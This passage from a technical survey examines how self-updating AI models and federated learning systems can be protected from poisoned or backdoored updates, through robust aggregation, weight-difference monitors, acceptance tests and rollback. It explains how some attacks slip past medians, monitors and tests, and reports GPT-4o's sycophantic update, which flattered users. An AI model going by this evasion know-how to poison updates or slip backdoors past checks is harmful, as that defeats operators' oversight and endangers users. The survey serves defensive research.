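The same privacy concern applies when updates come from users' conversations, and it is stronger for an assistant that serves one person. Google protects each phone's update by adding it to hundreds of others, but an assistant with a single user has no other updates to combine. Adding enough noise to hide what the person said would probably also hide what the assistant was meant to learn.

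A recipe log reveals even more, because replay needs the conversations. Keeping the log on the user's device would remove much of the problem, and a year of adapters, 29.2 GB in total, would fit on an ordinary laptop. But the conversations may still contain private information about other people, and if a cloud service does the training, as in MetaClaw, the training data leave the device anyway.

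Some AI services avoid the problem by storing almost no user data. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google's Private AI Compute keeps a user's inputs and the model's results only until it has answered the query, so that an attacker can't reach past data. An assistant that learns from conversations can't offer quite the same protection, even without a log, because its weights may retain some of what the user told it.

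Suppose an assistant trains on a user's conversation on day 40, and on day 100 the user asks it to forget that conversation. If the operator saves one full version a day, 61 saved versions may contain traces of the conversation, which is 976 GB at 16 GB each. The operator needs the log entry for day 40 to recalibrate the later updates, and then has to delete it. If the operator deletes the entry first, it must either go back to day 39, which loses two months of learning, or replay those two months without the conversation, which works only if it kept all the other conversations.

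The expiring keys in Eichner and colleagues' design would help with part of this. An operator could encrypt each day's log entry under a separate key, allow that key to be used only for removing updates, and destroy it when the user deletes the conversation. Their design also encrypts intermediate results under the same key as the original data, so both become unreadable when the key is destroyed. A self-updating model's current weights can't be handled this way, because they derive from every earlier update and must stay readable while the model is in use.

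## Finding a harmful update by comparing updates

An update is a list of thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell whether it is harmful just by reading it. Researchers have instead tried having the server compare a client's update with other clients' updates from the same round, the client's own earlier updates, or an update the server computes from trusted data.

### Other clients in the same round

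Plain averaging lets a single client move the global model as far as it likes. The *coordinate-wise median* prevents this. For each weight, the server sorts the values the clients sent and uses the middle one. The *trimmed mean* instead drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. The server chooses $k$, which should be at least the number of malicious clients and must be less than half of all clients.

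Suppose five clients propose changes to one weight, and the server uses $k = 1$:

| Proposed changes | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 10 | 2.8 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 10, 10, 10 | 6.42 | 7.03 | 10 |

If one client sends 10, the median stays among the honest clients' values, but if three do, the honest values become the outliers and the median moves to the harmful value of 10. Both rules remove unusual updates, so they depend on most clients being honest.

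Even when most clients are honest, malicious clients can move the median a long way if the honest clients' data differ widely. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two malicious clients both send 1.1. The median rises only slightly, from 1.0 to 1.1. But if the honest clients have very different data and send 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, two malicious clients sending 1.8 move the median from 1.0 to 1.8. Their values don't stand out, because an honest client also sent 1.8. In a real neural network, this can happen at many weights at once.

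In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, to train a model to recognise handwritten digits. An attack designed for this kind of rule raised the median's error rate from 6% to 13% when every client had a similar mix of digits, and from 6% to 43% when the mix differed between clients.

Backdoors were also hard to stop. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a model trained with the median misclassified 25% of ordinary images with or without the attack, but under attack the trigger worked 96% of the time. Discarding unusual values also removes what honest clients learned from unusual data, and even without an attack the median's 25% error rate was well above the 16% for plain averaging.

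### The client's own earlier updates

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each client with its own past. The server predicts what a client should send next and becomes suspicious if the client keeps sending something else. The prediction is the client's previous update plus a correction for how far the global model has moved since then:

$$\hat{\Delta}_k^{\,t} = \Delta_k^{\,t-1} + \hat{H}_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

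Here $\hat{\Delta}_k^{\,t}$ is the predicted update from client $k$ in round $t$, and $\hat{H}_t$ is an estimate of how much an update changes as the global model changes. The server calculates it from past rounds and uses the same estimate for every client.

In the one-weight example, local training always covers half the distance to the value that best fits the client's data, so $\hat{H}$ is −0.5. The global weight rose by 0.50 in the first round, so each client's second update should be 0.25 lower than its first. Client B's first update was +0.50, so its predicted second update is +0.25, which is exactly what B sends.

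FLDetector averages each client's prediction errors over the last 10 rounds to get a suspicion score. It then groups the clients by score, and if they fall into clearly separate groups, it flags the group with the higher scores. Checks begin in round 50. When FLDetector flags clients, the server removes them and restarts training.

The toy example also shows that this method can miss a client that is harmful but consistent. Client A, the malicious one, sends +2.30 in the first round. The prediction for the second is +2.05, which is what A sends, so its suspicion score is zero. A does its damage through bad data, which are the same in every round. A client that also multiplied its updates to gain influence would be easier to catch here, because its updates would change faster than predicted.

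In the FLDetector paper's experiments, the method became less accurate when there were more malicious clients, when clients' data varied more, and when attackers kept their updates close to the updates it predicted. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that in many cases FLDetector could not accurately identify the malicious clients, again because clients' data differed. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), detection methods often flag honest clients too, especially when some attackers are planting backdoors while others are trying to lower overall accuracy.

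The predictions are also too crude for some other uses. When Cao and colleagues developed FedRecover, they tried rebuilding a poisoned model with FLDetector's single shared estimate, and the rebuilt model could be little better than random guessing.

Comparing updates across rounds may remove the need for an honest majority of clients. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues present FLANDERS in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*. This filter treats the models clients send over successive rounds as a time series and looks for anomalies before the server combines them. They claim that it works even when malicious clients far outnumber honest ones, whereas earlier defences stop working when somewhere between 25% and 50% of clients are malicious.

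### An update the server computes itself

FLTrust gives the server a small set of clean examples, called the *root dataset*. In each round the server trains the global model on these examples, just as a client would, and uses the resulting update as a reference. It then processes the clients' updates as follows:

1. It calculates the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the reference. This is the client's trust score, except that a negative cosine counts as zero.
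2. It rescales every client's update to the same length as the reference.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

As a formula, with $\Delta_0$ for the reference and $s_k$ for the trust score of client $k$:

$$s_k = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k}\sum_k s_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

For a model with two weights, suppose the reference is (1, 0) and three clients, P, Q and R, respond:

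| Client | Update sent | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Q | (6, 8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| R | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0), with no weight |

A plain average would be (1.93, 2.87), mostly because of Q. FLTrust's result is (0.71, 0.69). Q still has some influence because its update points partly the same way as the reference, but the update's size no longer adds to that influence. Crab, the recovery method that chooses which updates to store, also uses a cosine, but measures it against the clients' combined update. Malicious clients can influence that combined update, unlike the examples in the root dataset.

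With 100 root examples and 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust kept the success rate of backdoors at or below 3% on all six datasets tested. Attacks on general accuracy raised the error rate by at most 4 percentage points over plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust also withstood an attack designed against it when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

The root dataset doesn't have to be large enough to train a good model. On the digits that varied between clients, a model trained only on the 100 root examples had an error rate of 21%, while FLTrust used the same examples to choose among the clients' updates and reached 5%. The server's own update also works better as a reference for judging the clients' updates than as part of the average. When it was added to the average with full trust, the attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%.

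The root dataset has to resemble the clients' data. When 80 of the 100 root images came from a single class of CIFAR-10, the error rate was 90% even without an attack, the same as random guessing among ten classes. With 40 images from one class, FLTrust still worked reasonably well. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset. They suggest having employees create it, and cite Google, which had its staff type on Gboard to produce such data.

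All these comparisons require the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The median and FLTrust need those updates only during a round, so a server could apply either in memory and keep no log. FLDetector has to recognise the same client from one round to the next, which is impossible with Google's phones because they are anonymous.

### Why detection usually comes late

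The median and FLTrust reduce the influence of suspicious values before an update reaches the global model, but they don't identify which clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues point out in their FedRecover paper that detection methods need enough updates from a client to judge it confidently, and that the client has often poisoned the model by then. Under FLDetector's schedule, for example, a client that attacks from the start has 49 rounds before the first check.

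The operator may not know when the attack began. If a score crosses a threshold in round 60, round 59 may also have contained harmful updates, so the operator can't simply return to the model from round 59.

A backdoor may go unnoticed until someone uses the trigger. For such cases, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* proposes FLForensics, which starts from an input the finished model misclassified and works back to the clients responsible. In experiments, its accuracy was at or near 100%, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients as malicious. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged at least 8. FLForensics needs information from past training rounds, so it depends on the kind of log that phone systems avoid keeping.

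### Applying the comparisons to a self-updating model

A single lineage produces one update at a time, so there are no other updates to include in a median. An operator could create them by splitting a day's training data into five parts, training a separate copy of the model on each part from the same starting weights, and taking the median of the five updates. A single bad conversation would then affect only one of the five. This approach is only an inference from how the median works, and it would take extra computation. It wouldn't help if the model wrote all five parts itself and the same error appeared in each.

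The lineage does have a history, but FLDetector's prediction assumes that a client's data stay roughly the same, so that its updates change mainly because the global model has changed. A self-updating model usually trains on new data each time. Suppose the one-weight model is at 1.00 and its user's work favours a value of 2.00. Training moves the weight up by 0.50, and the predicted next update is +0.25. The user then starts a different project that favours 0.50, so the next update is −0.50. The prediction is off by 0.75 although nothing has gone wrong.

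Conversely, a source that pulls the weight towards 5.60 every day would always match the prediction. An operator could still use the history to find days to check more closely, but would have to expect many false alarms and would miss steady drift.

The copies in a fleet are real peers, but comparing their updates can still miss an error they share. Suppose ten copies read the same web page and learn a false claim from it. Their updates agree closely, so the median keeps the error, and a copy that didn't read the page looks like the outlier. The second row of the five-client table shows the same failure, but here an attacker only has to control one page that all the copies read, without compromising any of them.

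The opposite error is also likely when copies do different work. Suppose one weight matters only to the maze agent in Fed-SE. The maze agent raises it by 1.0, and the other four agents don't change it. The median change is zero, so the fleet loses what the maze agent learned.

FLTrust's comparison seems the most useful of the three for both arrangements, because its reference doesn't come from peers or past updates. The operator would train the current version on a small trusted dataset and compare the resulting update with the one the model proposes. For a fleet, this could catch the false web page if the trusted data covered the same subject.

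The method handles new material poorly. A self-updating model is supposed to learn things that the operator's dataset doesn't contain, and an update about an unfamiliar subject may be at nearly a right angle to the reference. FLTrust would give it a score close to zero, the same score it would give a harmful update in that direction. The failure with a lopsided root dataset suggests that this is a serious problem. The method suits a model that keeps practising a known type of task, such as writing code, better than an assistant that learns about its user.

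### Inspecting what changed inside a language model

Language models offer another kind of comparison, between the model before and after an update. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main directions in which fine-tuning has changed a model. They subtract the old weights from the new ones, one weight matrix at a time, and break each difference down with a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

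$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each term is a simple pattern of change, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The direction $u_i$ describes how that pattern alters the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 40 directions per layer, the 20 strongest from each of two matrices.

While the model is in use, a monitor measures how closely its activations line up with each direction. It records the highest and lowest values on normal traffic and raises an alarm when an input produces a value outside that range. This assumes that a backdoor needs a strong change in the weights to work, and that this change rarely affects how the model processes ordinary inputs.

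The researchers tested this on nine set-ups with backdoored models, which refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of uses of a trigger the first time it appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. It did less well on models trained to forget a subject, recognising 36% to 95% of questions about that subject.

Methods that use only activations need examples of the bad behaviour, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger has none. In one case study, a standard statistical method separated inputs with the trigger from those without it when the researchers supplied 313 triggered examples, but failed with 10. Analysing the weight difference requires no examples, but it does require the old weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried the same analysis on the new weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost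 random on others. Operators therefore have a reason to save the version before each update, even if they never expect to restore it.

Applied to a self-updating model, the method would raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger, which could be long after the update went into use. The monitor would also need recalibrating after each update, because the directions change. After $n-1$ normal inputs, the next one has a chance of about $2/n$ of setting a new high or low on any single direction, so with $t$ directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, and the formula guarantees a false-alarm rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. An assistant that handles 100 requests a day would need seven years to reach that number. The formula describes a worst case, and an operator could run stored or public conversations through the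 model instead of waiting, as the researchers did.

An operator can do some inspection of an update before putting it into use. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the strongest directions in three publicly available models and found signs of what their developers had emphasised in fine-tuning, including mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check the findings for one model, OLMo, against its published training data. An operator could check in the same way whether the main directions in last night's update match what the assistant was supposed to be learning.

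*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in the difference between its activations before and after training. A SEAL update from one passage is narrow, but a night's training on a user's varied conversations is not, so its traces could be harder to read. If a harmful habit builds up over a hundred updates, it may not be among the strongest directions in any of them. Comparing the current weights with those from before those updates might reveal it, but that comparison also includes everything else the model learned in the meantime.

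### Harmful traits in harmless-looking text

If a self-updating model writes its own training data and the operator keeps that text, a person or another model could check it for anything harmful before training starts. This check would catch obvious problems, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which it fails.

Researchers gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format, then fine-tuned a second model on the remaining sequences. The second model also became fond of owls, although the numbers contained no mention of animals. In other experiments, the second model picked up harmful tendencies the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different starting models.

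A single lineage and a fleet both meet that condition. If a bad update gives one copy an unwanted trait, text it writes for the others could pass the trait on even if every sentence looks harmless. The experiments used separate fine-tuning runs rather than a chain of self-updates, so we don't know how strong the effect would be in a lineage. But an operator who finds a harmful update should treat all training text written after it as suspect, and should not use text written by the same family of models as trusted data for an FLTrust-style reference.

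## Testing an update before it takes effect

Weight changes give only indirect evidence of how an updated model will behave. An operator can also run the updated model on test problems while the old one stays in use, and switch only if the results are good enough. This check, called an *acceptance test*, needs only the updated model, so it works even when the server can't see individual updates.

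### Clients vote on the new global model

A federated server may have little data to test with, but its clients have plenty. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, had clients vote on each new global model. In their experiments, a round worked like this:

1. The server combines the updates into a candidate model. It sends the candidate to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the last 21 models it accepted.
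2. Each client runs these models on its own labelled images and counts the errors for each class. For cars, it counts the cars that a model mislabels and the other images that the model mislabels as cars.
3. The client calculates how much each error rate changed from one model to the next, and checks whether the latest changes are an outlier among the earlier ones.
4. If at least five clients vote against the candidate, the server discards it and continues from the previous model.

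Counting errors by class can reveal a change that doesn't show up in total accuracy. Suppose a model labels 900 of a client's 1,000 images correctly and mislabels 10 as birds, and a normal update changes the number mislabeled as birds by two or three. After a poisoned update, the model still gets 900 right but mislabels 25 as birds. The client would vote against the updated model because that number rose by 15.

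Andreina and colleagues tested this on photographs and handwritten digits. In the photographs, the backdoor made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. In the digits, the attack made it mislabel a whole class. No voting client had any images of the backdoored kind. The vote caught every poisoned update in both tasks and rejected at most 4.3% of clean ones. Some attackers first ran the same test on their updates using their own data, and the vote still caught 95% to 100% of those updates. The attackers couldn't see the other clients' images, so they couldn't tell how the model would do on them.

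How many attacks the vote caught depended on the settings. When clients compared an update with the last 11 models, the vote missed every attack on the digits. With the last 31 models, on one division of the photographs, it missed 60% of attacks when only clients voted. The method also needs more than a bare majority of clients to be honest, because some honest clients don't notice anything wrong. If half of the honest clients miss an attack, a group of ten can tolerate at most three malicious members. Each voting client has to download about 200 MB of old models, or about 20 MB with compression.

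The vote would transfer most directly to a fleet, where each copy could test the merged model on its own tasks. But if a merge damages only maze solving, only the maze agent will vote against it, and it will be outvoted. A fleet whose copies do different work might need to let each copy veto any merge that damages its own task.

A single lineage has no other clients, so its operator has to test updates alone. Andreina and colleagues also tried having the server test alone. On the photographs, it caught all the ordinary attacks but rejected 11% to 19% of clean updates, and on two of three divisions of the data it missed a third of the attacks designed to pass. A self-updating model may cause more false alarms, because the classifier in these tests had almost finished training, and a model that is still learning new things should change its pattern of errors more often.

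### A language model checks its own edits

Fan and colleagues ran an acceptance test on a model that edits its own weights. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which shows which way to change each weight to reduce the error. In these sessions, the software refused any code that calculated gradients, so the model had to work out for itself which weights to change.

A session started with the model's graded answers to 256 math practice problems. The model, which had 27 billion weights, could then run Python code up to 200 times to read and replace weights in a copy of itself. It could also run the copy up to 20 times to read the copy's activations or to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

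In one session with the basic set-up, the model noticed that 96% of its finished answers were correct but that about 80% of its answers ran out of space. It compared its average activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the difference as a direction $u$. It then weakened that direction slightly in two weight matrices of an early layer:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - 0.05\,u u^{T} W$$

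If $u$ is (1, 0) and the old matrix would have produced (2, 1), the new one produces (1.9, 1). The model had already tried similar edits in later layers, and in its tests they had mostly made things worse.

This edit raised accuracy from 22.4% to 29.6% on the problems the model had used for testing, but only from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 new ones. The new problems allowed longer answers, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, a model that tries many edits and keeps the best-scoring one will tend to overestimate how much that edit helps.

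This is why the reserved problems in the stricter set-up matter. There were 300 of them, and each final check used 256. In three of the eight sessions, the model's own tests had already rejected everything it tried. The other five sessions reached the check, with these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Session | Reserved problems | Model's decision | 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
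| 1 | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not evaluated |
| 6 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not evaluated |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

The model withdrew both edits that had no clear benefit, bringing its total to five withdrawals in eight sessions. The 9-billion-weight model had no such check when it submitted the edit that cut its accuracy to zero. The best edit, from session 8, raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 layers of one type. The share of answers that ran out of space then fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

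The check was much worse at ranking useful edits. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 had the same score on the reserved problems, but on the new problems one barely helped and the other was the best of all. Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens on the reserved problems and 16,384 on the new ones, which may explain part of the difference. An operator choosing by the check alone would have kept the edit from session 2.

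Fan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But the edits didn't build on one another, because each started from the original weights and replaced the previous edit. The problems were also all mathematical, so an edit that damaged the model's writing, for example, could have passed.

In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with random noise, which reduced the model's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model then examined the damaged copy and found a weight 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which restored accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Reverting to a saved copy would have restored the full 58.5%. Noise this strong is easy to find, and a harmful update from ordinary training would probably not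 stand out this way.

### Testing first, or rolling back after a fall

An operator could skip the acceptance test, put every update into use and roll back if performance drops. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg into a hole. The robot's skills went through 13 rounds of training, repeated with four random seeds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, the researchers replaced the newly trained version with one they had damaged by adding noise to its weights, which made 12 damaged versions.

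They tried three policies:

- *No test.* Every new version goes into use.
- *Test first.* The new version and the current one each attempt the task 30 times. The new version goes into use only if its average reward is no more than 10% below the current version's.
- *Rollback.* Every new version goes into use, but the previous one returns if performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

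| Policy | Damaged versions stopped or reversed | Undamaged versions refused or reversed | Average loss of reward when a damaged version arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 of 12 | None | 14.5% |
| Test first | 12 of 12 | 22.5% | None |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | None | 17.6% |

The perfect score for testing first isn't very informative, because Qin and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the damage would exceed the test's threshold. The damaged versions lost between 16.0% and 36.4% of their reward. The test also refused 22.5% of undamaged versions, a more useful result, although some of them may have been worse than the version in use. That rate ranged from zero with two of the seeds to half with another.

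Rollback missed three cases, all with the same seed, where reward fell by 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, just short of the threshold. In a separate test with weaker noise, some versions lost more than 12% of their reward on average without triggering a rollback. An operator could lower the threshold, but normal variation would then trigger more rollbacks. Rollback also happens only after the harmful version has been in use. In 11 of the 12 cases without a test, about one more round of training repaired the damage anyway. But the noise had made the robot worse at the task it was training on. A backdoor doesn't affect ordinary performance, so further training can improve performance without removing it.

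The choice of measure also mattered. Qin and colleagues used reward because the robot completed the task so rarely that a damaged version and a sound one could both have a success rate of zero. They had also built a safety layer to block dangerous movements, and at first judged it only by how many rule violations it prevented. It prevented at least 98% of them on five of six tasks, but did so by replacing nearly all of the robot's commands with zeros, so the robot barely moved. Similarly, an assistant that refused every request would score well on an acceptance test that counted only harmful answers.

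### The hundredth proposal

A self-updating model may propose a new update every night, and each test gives a harmful one another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a test lets through 5% of harmful updates, independently each time. The chance that at least one of 100 harmful updates passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$$

or 99.4%. For a planned series of 100 tests, the operator could allow each an error rate of 0.05%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. A deployed model has no fixed number of updates, though, so the operator needs a rule that works for an endless series.

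Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to test an update before it takes effect. It covers agent changes in general, including new prompts, memories, tools and workflows. Lonkar thinks the same principles can apply to weight changes, but that these may need extra controls, for example on where the training data came from.

Under this rule, the agent can't change a proposal once testing begins, and every proposal gets a fresh set of test examples. The operator chooses in advance one or more main goals and a list of protected abilities. Each test then produces a cautious estimate of the improvement:

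$$L_j = \bar d_j - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e_j)}{n}} - \left(\bar w_j + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e_j)}{m}}\right), \qquad e_j = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}$$

Here $\bar d_j$ is the average improvement of proposal $j$ on $n$ fresh examples, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. The bracketed term allows for an evaluator, such as a language model, that scores answers too high. The operator estimates this error, $\bar w_j$, by comparing the evaluator with a more trustworthy one on $m$ other examples. The square roots allow for chance. $\alpha$ is the total error the operator will accept, $R$ is the number of tests per proposal, and $e_j$ is the share of $\alpha$ available to each part of each test.

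The shares shrink in proportion to $1/j^2$, so their sum never exceeds $\alpha$, however many proposals there are. To pass, a proposal needs an $L_j$ that reaches a chosen minimum for at least one main goal and doesn't fall below a chosen tolerance for any protected ability. It must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on which tools the agent may use, and then pass a trial with limited use.

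This protection requires large deductions and a lot of test data. With a total error of 5%, two tests per proposal, and 5,000 examples for each of $n$ and $m$, the rule deducts 13.3 percentage points from the measured improvement of the first proposal to allow for chance, and 22.5 points from that of the hundredth. If an exact answer checker makes the allowance for the evaluator unnecessary, the deductions fall to 4.4 and 7.5 points. Testing one proposal a night would still take more than 1.8 million fresh problems a year for each test.

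Even the best edit in Fan and colleagues' experiment would fail Lonkar's rule. It gained 6.6 points on 490 problems, but the rule deducts 14.1 points from a first proposal tested on so few. Fan and colleagues used a less cautious statistical test and found the gain highly significant. Lonkar's formula assumes little beyond upper and lower limits on scores, so it has to allow for much more variation than usually occurs.

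The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

1. The test examples are fresh and independent of one another. Twenty requests from one user's project are not independent, and examples stop being fresh once their results have helped to shape a later proposal.
2. The operator fixes the tests and their pass marks before seeing any results.
3. The more trustworthy evaluator really measures the ability in question.

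The guarantee also covers only the kinds of task in the test, so it no longer applies if the user starts asking for something different.

The evidence for the rule comes from a simulation with made-up scores. Each of 3,000 runs had ten proposals, about half of them harmful, and in one condition the evaluator rated every proposal far too highly. At least one harmful proposal passed in 2,997 runs when Lonkar left out the correction for the evaluator, and none passed when it was included. The full rule rejected about a third of the beneficial proposals with 5,000 examples and accepted them all with 20,000. Lonkar says the rule still needs to be tested on a real agent.

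### Small losses that add up

Repeated testing also has the opposite problem, in which every single loss is too small to detect. Suppose a model answers 60% of 400 test problems correctly. The standard error, the typical size of the random variation in this score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. If each update costs the model one point, a comparison with its immediate predecessor can't reliably distinguish the loss from chance. After ten updates, accuracy has fallen to 50%. A comparison with the first version now shows a ten-point loss, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.5 points if each version answers its own set of 400 problems.

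Testing both versions on the same problems helps, because differences in difficulty then matter less. Fan and colleagues did this with 256 problems, but the standard error was still 1.2 to 1.5 points, so a one-point loss would be hard to detect there too.

Qin and colleagues' test would let much larger losses build up, because it accepts a new version with up to 10% less reward than the current one. Thirteen updates that each lost 9% would all pass and leave only 29% of the original reward. BaFFLe has a similar weakness, because clients compare each candidate only with recently accepted models. Andreina and colleagues left out older models because those models' larger error changes could make clients reject a sound update.

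When Wang and colleagues ran SEAL on 100 passages, it forgot almost everything it had learned from the earlier ones, which suggests that forgetting is a real danger for models that update themselves. A test of only the newest passage would not have detected the loss.

A fixed early version is therefore a better standard for abilities the model must not lose, and the operator has good reason to save that version anyway, in case of a rollback. Lonkar's rule compares protected abilities with a fixed version in this way. If the operator wants to replace the fixed version, the new one must first pass a test against the old one. The total loss then has a known limit:

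$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\Big(\epsilon + \sum_k \rho_k\Big)$$

Here $Q(A)$ is the current version's true score on a protected ability, and $Q(A^{(0)})$ is the first fixed version's score. The current version may score at most $\epsilon$ below the latest fixed version, and each fixed version at most $\rho_k$ below the one before it. If the operator has replaced the fixed version four times, with a tolerance of one point each time, and the current tolerance is two points, the model can be at most six points below where it started. This limit holds only if the test stays the same throughout, and the total chance of error, $\alpha$, still applies.

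An early version is a poor standard for anything the model has learned since. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% over a year and then fell to 62%, the model would still pass a comparison with the early version. An operator could also compare each update with the best version so far and add new skills to the list of protected abilities as the model learns them.

### When the test lacks the trigger

A model with a backdoor can pass any acceptance test that doesn't contain the trigger. Adding more problems of the same kind to the test barely helps. If a trigger appears in one of every million ordinary requests, a random sample of 400 requests has a 0.04% chance of including it, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.5% chance. Andreina and colleagues point out that defenders can't measure how well a backdoor works, because only the attacker knows which inputs activate it.

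The clients in their experiments could still detect the backdoor because planting it had changed the model's other errors. That evidence comes from image classifiers with about ten classes, and from attacks in which one client tried to replace the whole global model in a single round. A language model has no such short list of classes. An operator could instead group test problems by subject or type of request and look for unusual changes in each group, but nobody has shown that this would reveal a backdoor in a self-updating model. If the model picked up the backdoor gradually from poisoned web pages, each update would probably have smaller side effects.

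Inspecting the weight changes may catch problems that the test missed. Some backdoors may pass both checks, and the operator might first learn of one from a user's report, weeks and many updates later.

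## Returning to an earlier version

When an operator learns of harmful behaviour in a model already in use, rollback is usually the quickest remedy. It requires a stored version and a date before which the model was sound, and it discards every good update made since that date.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was so eager to please that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which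 took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI trained the new version of GPT-4o; the model did not update itself. The new version combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

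The rollback worked without OpenAI needing to identify which change caused the fault. But it removed every change in the update, including improvements to how the model used memory and recent data. This was also close to the easiest case for rollback, because OpenAI had to undo only one update, knew its release date and noticed the fault within days.

### Why a federated server often lacks the date

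A federated server produces a new version of the model every round, and a malicious client may have taken part from the beginning, so often the only version that is certainly sound is the untrained one from before round 1. Suppose 10% of a large population of clients are malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round. The chance that the first round includes no malicious client is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the chance that none of the first five rounds includes one is 0.5%.

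FedRecover and FedEraser both go back to the starting model. This is safe, but the server then has to rebuild everything, and the further back it goes, the more it depends on clients that may have left.

Jiang and colleagues designed Crab to accept a version that the malicious clients have affected a little. Once the server knows who they are, it goes through its stored rounds in order. For each round it combines the updates with and without the malicious clients, and the length of the difference is their influence in that round. It also measures the influence of the benign clients. It then restores the latest version $j$ that satisfies

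$$\sum_{i \le j} h_i \;\le\; \beta \sum_{i \le j} b_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the harmful influence in stored round $i$, $b_i$ is the benign influence, and $\beta$ is a fraction the operator chooses. (Jiang and colleagues don't specify how to reduce the benign side to a single number, so this version of the formula assumes a length there too.) With $\beta$ at 0.3, the value they used, the choice might look like this:

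| Stored version | Harmful influence so far | Benign influence so far | Limit (0.3 × benign) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.2 | No |

The server restores version 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1 it would have gone back to version 1, and with $\beta$ at 0.4 it would have kept version 4.

Because the limit rises as benign influence accumulates, the server can keep a model affected by an early attack. If the malicious clients had an influence of 0.5 in the first round and then stopped, version 1 would exceed its limit of 0.3, but every later version would be within its limit. The server would pick version 4, the newest, and roll back nothing. The rule also depends on what the server stored, because a malicious client with no stored updates counts as having had no influence.

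Jiang and colleagues tested Crab on three sets of small images, with 20 clients and 40 rounds. When few clients were malicious, the server typically returned to a round between 5 and 7, discarding more than 80% of the rounds. When half were malicious, it returned to round 2 or 3.

The remaining clients continued training from the restored version, aided by recalibrated updates. On handwritten digits, with half the clients planting a backdoor, accuracy rose from 46.69% in the poisoned model to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% after full retraining. Under the same attack, the recovered models reached 78.97% on clothing images and 46.61% on CIFAR-10 colour photographs. These results are for the whole recovery procedure, and Jiang and colleagues did not report the restored versions' accuracy before further training.

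### A fixed limit for each client

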